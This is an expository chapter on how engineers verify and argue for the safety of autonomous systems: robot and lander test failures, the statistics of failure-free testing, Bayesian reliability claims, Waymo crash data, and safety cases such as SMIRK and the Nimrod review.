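Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) describe the space-debris arm in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*. The arm finds a grasping point on a spent rocket motor, grips it and pulls it closer. They began verifying the system when its development was almost complete, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025). They tested it in a weightless simulation with a 500-kilogram spacecraft and a 9-kilogram target. They also tested it on a laboratory rig, where one robot arm grasped the target while a second held it and moved it as if it were floating.

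In simulation, the arm pulled the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres and the gripper applied a force of 180 newtons, as required. On the rig, a safety mode kept the pull below 0.3 metres, and the gripper could not always reach 180 newtons, which was its maximum. Runtime monitors, which checked recordings of each run against the requirements, reported both violations. The researchers then relaxed the requirements to 0.2 to 0.5 metres and 100 to 180 newtons, and the system met them.

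Changing a requirement to suit the hardware is reasonable only if the new version still serves its purpose. The researchers took the new limits from experiments. They also deliberately reduced the grip to 40 newtons, and the monitors detected the target slipping out, which gave some further support for a minimum force. Meeting the revised requirement on the rig cannot establish whether 100 newtons would hold a real rocket motor in orbit, which is a question of validation.

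The target had to be motionless before contact, and the researchers gave it no initial movement in both the simulation and the rig. Comparing the two therefore also could not test this assumption. The researchers acknowledge that a deployed system would need a way to check that the target is motionless.

### The lunar lander that rejected a correct reading

On 26 April 2023, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace nearly stopped about 5 kilometres above the Moon, while its software calculated that it was on the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. In its account, ispace (2023) traces the error to when the lander crossed a crater rim, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres.

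The laser rangefinder, which SpaceNews identifies as the sensor involved, correctly measured a sudden increase in altitude. But the software also estimated altitude itself, and a filter rejected measurements that differed too much from that estimate. Engineers had included the filter to protect the lander from a broken sensor. The filter treated the correct reading as a fault, and the software stopped using the sensor's altitude data.

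The company had run many landing simulations, but it changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. It later concluded that the simulations had not adequately represented the terrain on the route to the new site. The simulations therefore lacked coverage as well as realism. Even a perfect simulator would not have revealed the error unless someone had flown the simulated lander over that rim. Engineers should have asked which earlier test results still applied when the site changed, just as they would after a change to the software.

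The company's second lander crashed in June 2025 for a different reason. ispace (2025) found an anomaly in the laser rangefinder. According to Moon Monday, a newsletter on lunar exploration, the rangefinder was a different model from the first lander's, which the supplier had discontinued. It gave correct readings only once the lander was about a kilometre above the surface, too late for it to slow down. *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that company officials said the software corrections had worked, but that they had not yet established exactly what went wrong with the hardware. Better terrain simulations could not have revealed a rangefinder problem that the sensor model left out.

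### Correcting one method with another

In both space projects, a physical result exposed a mistake in the earlier evidence. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western et al., 2016) proposes looking for such disagreements deliberately. When two methods give different results for the same requirement, the researchers investigate which model or requirement is wrong.

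One test case was a robot that hands table legs to a person. The robot was supposed to let go only when its sensors indicated that the person was looking at the leg, had a hand on it and was pulling gently. The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.

The first formal model gave a success rate of almost 100%. The first simulation gave 80 successes in 100 runs, because the robot sometimes dropped the leg, which the researchers had not considered. They then had the real robot pick up and carry a leg 100 times, and it dropped it 3 times. Drops were too frequent in the simulation because it used placeholder values for properties such as the leg's weight, but it had revealed a real kind of failure.

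Next, ten volunteers each took part in ten handovers, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to sense the person's pull seven times and lost track of the person's hand three times. The researchers adjusted the simulator to reproduce these failures, and 439 of 500 simulated runs (87.8%) then succeeded.

Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model barely changed its answer. The model let each sensor try again and again until it gave the right reading, whereas the researchers had measured errors per handover. Once they allowed only one reading per handover, the model gave 90.0%. It reached 88.0%, the same as the trials, after they also added dropped legs and a rare software crash. The calculation is short enough to do by hand. The pull sensor worked in 91 of 98 handovers and the hand sensor in 95 of 98, the grip held 98% of the time, and the software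 ran without crashing 99.8% of the time:

(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The last figure comes from the simulator, where the control program crashed in one of the 500 runs because another component did not respond in time. This never happened in the trials. The load on the simulating computer may have caused the crash, but the researchers could not rule out the same failure on the real robot, so they kept it in the model.

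The researchers fitted both the simulator and the formal model to the same 100 handovers, so the final figures of 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0% do not independently confirm one another. Their agreement shows that the known kinds of failure account for the total, but it adds little evidence that the total is right. The 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 80% to 93%, and all of that range is high enough for the laboratory requirement and too low for the factory one. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the close match overstates the simulator's accuracy, since the rates of individual failures differed more.

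Each method also tested a requirement that another missed. The robot had to move its hand slowly whenever it was within 10 centimetres of the person. The simulated person never came that close, so 500 simulations never tested this requirement, but the trials tested it 90 times. The robot also had to keep hold of the leg if the person was not ready. The volunteers were always ready, so only the simulations and the formal model tested that requirement.

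One disagreement between the simulations and the physical trials revealed a badly written check in the simulator. The robot had to hand over the leg whenever the person was ready, and it did so in all 446 simulations that tested this but in only 88 of 98 trials. In the trials, people watched what the volunteers did, but the simulator's check counted the person as ready only if the sensors reported it, so it could not register a sensor error as a failure.

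All three methods covered only people who knew the robot and wanted the handover to succeed. Eight of the ten volunteers worked or studied in robotics, and each volunteer practised until they completed three handovers in a row. A factory planning to use the robot with new staff would need further trials with such staff.

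## How much failure-free operation would show that failures are rare enough?

A hundred trials were enough to show that a robot completes roughly nine handovers in ten. People expect cars and aircraft to fail far less often. The rarer failures have to be, the longer a system must operate without one to show that they are rare enough.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant average rate *r*, per hour or per mile, and testers run it for an exposure of *T* hours or miles. Split *T* into *n* small pieces. The chance of a failure in any one piece is about *rT*/*n*, so the chance of getting through them all is (1 − *rT*/*n*)ⁿ. As the pieces shrink, this approaches:

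P(no failures) = exp(−*rT*)

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. A system that fails once every 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing, so 1,000 clean hours do little to rule out that rate. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, testers have to run the system for so long that a system failing at rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

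exp(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *T* ≈ 3/*r*

In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

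Aviation targets are stricter, usually less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical systems on airliners. Demonstrating this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

The formula can also convert a number of failure-free hours into an upper bound on the failure rate. NASA's Remote Agent went through about 300 hours of system-level tests without the deadlock that later stopped it in space. Even if those tests had matched the flight perfectly, they would have shown only that the deadlock's rate was below 3/300, or 1 per 100 hours. At that rate, the deadlock had an 18% chance of appearing within 20 hours, roughly how long the agent had been in control when engineers noticed the problem.

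### Why testing alone falls short

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if a critical system meets a target of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

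In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether any statistical testing could confirm such a target for software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so testers running 10,000 copies side by side would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

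They then examined several possible shortcuts, including extrapolating from debugging. As programmers find and fix bugs, the failure rate falls, and a statistical model can project the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so each improvement takes longer than the last. Littlewood and Strigini found this pattern in a command and control system, where the ratio of total testing time to estimated average time to failure rose from 22 after 40 failures to 70 after 130.

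Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict. To show that a particular set of versions almost never fails together, testers would have to test for coincident failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

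Testing faster than real time works for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect one failure at the target rate. Testing a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would take more than a million years. For cars, simulation and importance sampling can save time if the simulator is realistic enough.

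Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what an observer should believe after a clean record. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least *t* more failure-free hours is:

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first see a billion, unless other evidence justifies strong confidence at the start.

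Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could make up for too little failure-free operation. A proof still depends on its model of the world, and a development team's track record helps only a little. If a method has produced *n* successful systems in *n* attempts, and nobody had a prior opinion of the method, the probability that the next system succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini expected combining all this evidence to raise confidence, but not enough to meet the strictest targets.

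One approach is to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need such extreme reliability. Past British nuclear guidance did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting a claim of that failure rate at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 representative demands without a failure, which is a practical test for many shutdown systems. An independent safety mechanism can then provide the rest of the protection.

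Real cars also have accidents, so a test with no deaths is the most favourable case. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars had the human death rate, measuring it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take their fleet of 100 cars about 400 years. In a 2025 mailing-list exchange, the software engineer Derek Jones called this figure silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year could cover the distance in 14 years. They would cover the 275 million miles in less than six months. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, pointed out in reply that RAND was asking how to decide whether to allow mass operation in the first place, and a fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass operation.

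### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation makes three assumptions that are not strictly true of a car: the failure rate is constant, the system does not change, and the test conditions match those of later use.

The failure rate can vary with conditions as long as the mixture of conditions stays the same, because *r* can stand for the average rate. Suppose a car fails ten times as often in snow as on clear roads, and 1% of its test miles are in snow. If it moves to a region where 20% of miles are in snow, its average failure rate rises to about 2.6 times the tested figure, even though its rate in each condition is unchanged.

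A large fleet can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A thousand cars in the same city share the same software and drive in the same weather and roadworks. If a fault depends on an unusual event, such as a citywide failure of traffic lights, it can go unnoticed until that event happens and then affect many cars at once. Running a thousand cars for a month therefore gives much less information about such events than running one car for a thousand months.

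Software updates are an even greater difficulty. Suppose RAND's fleet of 100 cars receives new software every month, and assessors count only the miles driven on the current version. The fleet drives about 1.8 million miles a month. If there are no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is about 164 per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate. Discarding all earlier evidence is too harsh, because most updates are probably improvements. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad correction can make a program less reliable by any amount, and the only statistical way to rule this out is another long run without failures.

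Strigini accepts that these assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under ideal assumptions, with every mile counting in full, will be no stronger under realistic ones. Butler and Finelli reason similarly that if testing is impractical when the failure rate is constant, it will be no easier when testers must also find out how the rate varies.

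### Starting from what is already known

Before putting a car on the road, a responsible developer will have verified parts of it, run simulations and added safety mechanisms, as well as test-driven it. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. Assessors express their initial belief as a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and then update it as evidence arrives. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior's details.

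Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less than a full prior distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with a single expert belief about a claim. The method considers every prior consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. Suppose assessors have confidence θ that the death rate per mile is no higher than a demanding engineering target ε. They want to support the more modest claim that it is no higher than *p*. In the worst case, a good car only just meets the target, and a bad car is only just worse than *p*, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. After *n* miles without a death,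 the confidence in the claim is at least:

θ exp(−ε*n*) / [θ exp(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*pn*)]

Let *p* be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be a hundred times lower. With θ = 0.9, the odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, because a bad car is more likely to have killed someone by then:

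*n* = ln(19/9)/(*p* − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. But if assessors begin with 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. The two methods give about the same answer when the initial confidence is 50%, and an assessor who is already 95% confident needs no road evidence. The method never supports a claim stricter than ε, however far the cars drive.

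Most of the saving therefore comes from the initial 90%, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They would set θ from the share of similar systems, verified in the same way, that turned out to be as safe as intended. Eight successes in eight attempts would give exactly 90% under Littlewood and Strigini's formula. But each success would mean a death rate below about one per nine billion miles, and confirming that for a single earlier system would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Developers have no such record for driverless cars, so the 90% would have to rest largely on engineering judgement.

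A single death also sharply increases the mileage required. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. In the worst case, a good car is that safe, so a death is far more likely to have come from a bad car. By their formula, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million under the standard statistical method. A company that benefits from a strong prior while its record is clean must accept this higher requirement after a fatal accident.

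The approach is more useful for moderate targets. If a farm or factory vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, starting with the same 90% confidence that it meets a target ten times stricter reduces the requirement from about 3,000 failure-free miles to fewer than 1,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that conservative Bayesian inference could make testing road vehicles feasible if confidence is already relatively high.

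Assessors can also use the method to reuse evidence after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and its developer wants to move it to another. If assessors are certain that the second city is no more dangerous, all the earlier miles count. If they are 99% certain, Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million miles there. At 80%, they require 170 million, more than they required in the first city, because the assessors' direct confidence in the car applied only to the first city, and for the second they have only a comparison with the first.

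*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a similar example of a car tested in winter and then used in summer. Although the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

Assessors need detailed failure records as well as sound formulas. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, not which kind, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

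### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths. RAND's figures for human drivers are 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the 3/*r* rule, a car could show that its crash rate is no higher than the human rate after about 1.6 million miles without a crash, and do the same for injuries after about 3.9 million miles without one.

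Bishop (2016) replied to the RAND report in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* and proposed counting crashes for this reason. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal when a computer drives. Thomas (2016) answered in the same discussion that the comparison with human drivers holds only if the driverless cars encounter the same conditions equally often.

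It also requires crashes to be no more deadly than before. Human drivers have roughly one death per 174 reported crashes. If a driverless car had half as many crashes, but each was three times as likely to kill, its death rate would be 50% higher than that of human drivers. This could happen if the software were excellent at avoiding low-speed crashes but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed. Common crashes and fatal ones would have different causes, so a low crash rate would be weak evidence of a low death rate.

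Takeovers by safety drivers are even more frequent, and developers often track them. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning but unsuitable for supporting safety claims. The number of takeovers can fall because the software improved, because the company chose easier roads, or because it told its drivers to wait longer before intervening.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, now has enough data to test this reasoning. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares all its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its totals of 841, 357 and 55 fewer crashes.

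| Type of crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,025 | About 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 435 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

These numbers are strong evidence that the taxis were involved in far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been in those areas. Chance cannot explain a difference of more than 800 crashes. Waymo produced the analysis itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, based on about 50 million driverless miles.

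In this case, the drop in less severe crashes understated the drop in serious ones. If serious crashes had fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes, Waymo would have had about ten instead of three. IIHS found the same tendency, with only 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The ratio of minor to severe crashes might not change in the same favourable way for another company's cars, so assessors cannot simply convert a crash rate into a death rate.

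The 95% figure is also imprecise because it rests on only about three serious crashes. Even if the human benchmark is exactly right, a count that small is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The evidence about deaths is weaker still. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of RAND's 275 million, and one death would raise the requirement to 435 million. The national rate may also be the wrong comparison, because it includes rural roads and motorcycles. Waymo has used human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. If human drivers kill fewer people per mile on such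 roads, showing that Waymo's cars are safer will take more miles.

The total also combines several cities, and IIHS found that results varied among them. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. A new city would probably benefit from the same software, but the average does not show how large the benefit would be.

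Almost none of this evidence existed before deployment. From 2009 to 2015, Google's test fleet, later Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Human drivers would have about one reported injury over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads and 10 billion in simulation. Driving 20 million road miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 15 per 100 million miles, which is nearly 14 times the human rate.

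Strigini compares this problem to certifying airliners. Regulators can see afterwards that most types of large airliner have had few accidents. When they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be as safe or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

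## How is the evidence put together into a case for deployment?

People who decide whether to put a new airliner or driverless car into service have to weigh proofs, simulations, trials and statistics together. A safety case is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Some regulators require one by law, and many developers write one even when they don't have to.

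### Why separate results do not add up

Suppose the developers of a driverless car have three results. They have proved that the car stops in time whenever it estimates the distance to a pedestrian to within 2 metres. Tests show that its estimates are that accurate 99% of the time. They have also proved, for 500 photographs of pedestrians, that slight changes to the pixels do not change the neural network's answer.

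The tests support the assumption behind the braking proof, but only if the developers ran them at the speeds and in the weather the car will meet. The proof about photographs adds much less. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) concludes that robustness around individual images is not evidence that the whole system is robust. None of the three results shows how often the car fails to detect a pedestrian at all. This gap can be easy to miss in a list of results, but it becomes obvious when someone tries to argue from them that the car stops for pedestrians.

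Combining failure rates is also risky, because components can fail together, as separately written versions of a program do. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. But if low sun blinds both in 1 encounter in 200, they fail together at least fifty times as often. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advise developers to look for experimental data on how failures coincide.

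### Claims, arguments and evidence

A common way to write a safety case is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is factual material such as a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A broad claim such as "the robot is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers divide it into subclaims until evidence can support each one directly.

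Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use CAE in a set of argument templates that the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl. They allow only five kinds of step:

- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, such as one subclaim for each hazard.
- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, for example by replacing "rarely" with a number.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing.
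- **Calculation or proof** derives a claim mathematically.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim directly to a piece of evidence.

Each step in the argument needs a side claim that explains why the step is justified. For example, NASA's engineers checked a simplified model of the Remote Agent instead of its code. The side claim for that substitution would be that the model contains every relevant error in the code, which nobody had proved. Writing the side claim down shows reviewers where the argument is weakest.

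Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses a diagram to present the same kind of reasoning. Its main elements are goals, which are claims, and solutions, which are items of evidence. Strategies explain how a goal divides into smaller goals. Other symbols mark the context in which a goal applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a strategy. A small diamond marks a goal that does not yet have support.

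### A small safety case

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that researchers and companies in Sweden built for a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image, and the car brakes if the object is a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the part that recognises pedestrians. A simplified version looks like this:

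| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements in the conditions it was designed for |
| Context | A simulated single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright |
| Subclaim 1 | The requirements address both hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason |
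| Evidence | A hazard analysis, a formal inspection of the requirements, and braking-distance calculations that support the four-second threshold |
| Subclaim 2 | The trained network meets its numerical requirements on new images |
| Evidence | Tests on 208,884 images by engineers who had not helped to develop the network |
| Subclaim 3 | The complete system brakes when it should and only then |
| Evidence | 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with other objects |
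| Defeater | The network reports a false detection in 0.21% of images, above the limit of 0.1% |
| Answer | An added anomaly detector rejects unfamiliar objects and reduces the figure to 0.015% |

A defeater is a stated reason why the argument might fail. The false detections are a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that a claim is untrue. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. SMIRK has one too, because all the "other objects" in its tests were simple shapes such as cubes and pyramids. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator offered very little variety in non-pedestrian objects. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the system would brake for a deer or a road sign.

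The anomaly detector is a second neural network that compresses the part of the image around a detected object and tries to reconstruct it. Because it was trained on the same images as the pedestrian network, it reconstructs familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction error is too large, SMIRK ignores the object.

The detector also rejects some real pedestrians, so the share missed within 50 metres rises almost eighteenfold, from 0.18% to 3.2%, though it stays below the limit of 7%. An answer to one defeater can weaken another part of the argument, so engineers have to recheck the whole case each time they add one.

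In the tests for Subclaim 3, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 encounters with pedestrians and never braked for another object. It still hit the pedestrian in two encounters where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. These count as passes because the requirement covers when the car starts to brake, not whether it stops in time.

### What learned components add

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. York first published it as guidance in 2021, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an updated version. The method has six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern, a partly blank argument that developers complete with their own claims and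 evidence.

Developers first translate the system's safety requirements into measurements of a trained network. In Paterson and colleagues' example, a car must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate each sign to within 1.2 metres. The network's requirement combines all three into a single average score of at least 0.90. A network could in principle reach that score while breaking one of the three requirements, so the case must include evidence that the chosen score rules this out.

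The training data need requirements of their own. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists four properties:

- **Relevance:** the data match the conditions of use. Aerial photographs of roads, for instance, are a poor basis for training a car's camera system.
- **Completeness:** the data cover the expected variations. With 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations, and developers must identify the missing ones and explain why the gaps are acceptable.
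- **Accuracy:** the labels are right. In one study of eye disease, a network made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote.
- **Balance:** no important group is too rare. The data behind one model for predicting kidney failure came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use it for women too.

AMLAS also requires three separate sets of data. Developers train the network on one and use another for their own tests. A different team keeps the third, the verification data, hidden from the developers. If developers could see an image that the network gets wrong, they could train it to handle that image without correcting the general weakness. The verification team looks for realistic cases that are likely to cause failures, so the error rate on this data is not an estimate of the error rate in normal use.

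SMIRK shows how hard it is to make data sets both separate and representative. The simulator offered only eight human figures, so Borg and colleagues kept the sets separate by using three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for verification. As a result, the network was tested on a child and a construction worker, neither of which appeared in its training data. This was a demanding test of generalisation, but it left the training data incomplete.

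Evidence about the finished network includes test results for each important group and condition, and a log of the choices made during training. Developers must also check the version they will install. Paterson and colleagues describe a network that has to be compressed to run on a car's small computer, which stores the network's numbers less precisely. The earlier test results may no longer apply, so developers repeat the tests on that computer.

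Adelard's template for a learned sensor combines evidence from real and simulated trials with evidence about how the developers built and checked the sensor. Another template adds a safety monitor that tracks the surroundings and the system's health and behaviour, so that the case depends less on the learned component. Bloomfield and colleagues intend the templates as an aid to thinking, and warn that users can't just fill in the blanks.

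AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues say developers must combine it with a method for assuring the whole system. For networks that keep learning in use, a case would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, says this is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

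UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, is the main standard for complete vehicles that is built around a safety case. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, and sets out how to build and evaluate the safety argument. The current third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless trucks. UL 4600 takes what Bloomfield and colleagues call an outcome-based approach, which sets objectives but lets developers choose how to show they have met them. Developers can also use it with other standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines it with an international standard for automated driving.

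### Keeping the argument in step with the evidence

A safety case becomes outdated when the evidence behind it changes, and copying new results into it by hand is slow and introduces mistakes. Abeywickrama and colleagues built a tool in 2025, PRISM2GSN, that automates part of this work, and tried it on their nuclear inspection robot:

1. An engineer edits the file of properties that the robot must satisfy, and saves it.
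2. The tool runs the probabilistic model checker PRISM on the robot's model and collects the results.
3. It generates a new GSN argument. The top goal is that the robot satisfies the properties, and each property has its own subgoal, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution.
4. The engineer opens the argument in an editor and adds notes by hand, such as which claims still need evidence from operation.

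Engineers still have to link results from the other model checker, FDR4, by hand. The tool also updates the argument when the property file changes, but not when the model changes. If an engineer doubled the model's assumed risk of entering a forbidden zone on each move, the risk for a whole mission would nearly double, but the argument would apparently stay the same until someone saved the property file again.

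Automatic updates keep the argument consistent with the results, but people still have to interpret them. For a probability query, PRISM returns a number such as 3.9%, and someone must decide whether that is low enough. The tool also cannot detect a formula that differs from its English description, such as the one that was meant to guarantee Caution mode after every warning but required it only once.

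### Arguments written to reach a conclusion

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they start with the claim they hope to support. This encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits a belief and overlook evidence against it.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct. The danger had been part of the design for decades. A safety case prepared between 2001 and 2005 should have revealed it, but the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and never properly assessed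 the hazard from the duct.

The Review found that the safety case's independent adviser had not properly checked the work. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be shorter, easier to understand, and written by people close to the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

Even a careful and open case can contain an error that its reviewers miss. One of SMIRK's requirements is that the system may miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images. With the anomaly detector, it did so in 2.3%. But the limit in the results table is 3%, and the independent testers concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. One of the two limits may be a typing error, but under the requirement as written, the system failed. Without the anomaly detector the figure was 0.13%, so the detector, which was added to deal with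 false detections, caused this failure.

The misses also tend to cluster within sequences. If they were scattered at random, only about 0.4% of sequences would have two or more. A single missed image does little harm, but several in a row can delay or prevent braking. SMIRK's design could make such runs longer because the system keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

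Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a stricter approach to safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly because they had seen existing ones work poorly for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Anyone writing a safety case must explain in ordinary language why the system has the claimed properties. Wherever possible, each step of the argument must be deductive, meaning that the claim has to be true if everything supporting it is true. They must also search systematically for reasons to doubt the argument, called defeaters, and record them with the answers so that later reviewers can judge both.

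One way to search for defeaters is to write a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends this as a remedy for confirmation bias. Adelard also held two workshops where outside specialists looked for defeaters in its templates.

A counter-case for SMIRK might claim that it does not reliably detect construction workers, and the published results offer some support. Across all distances, the anomaly detector raised the number of missed images from 4,255 to 7,017, and about 92% of the increase came from the construction worker. Misses of this figure rose from 54 to 2,600, out of about 69,000 images, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. This is probably because the detector rejects whatever looks unlike its training data, which included no construction workers. The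 problem is not visible in the overall miss rate, but a reviewer trying to prove SMIRK unsafe for some group would probably find it.

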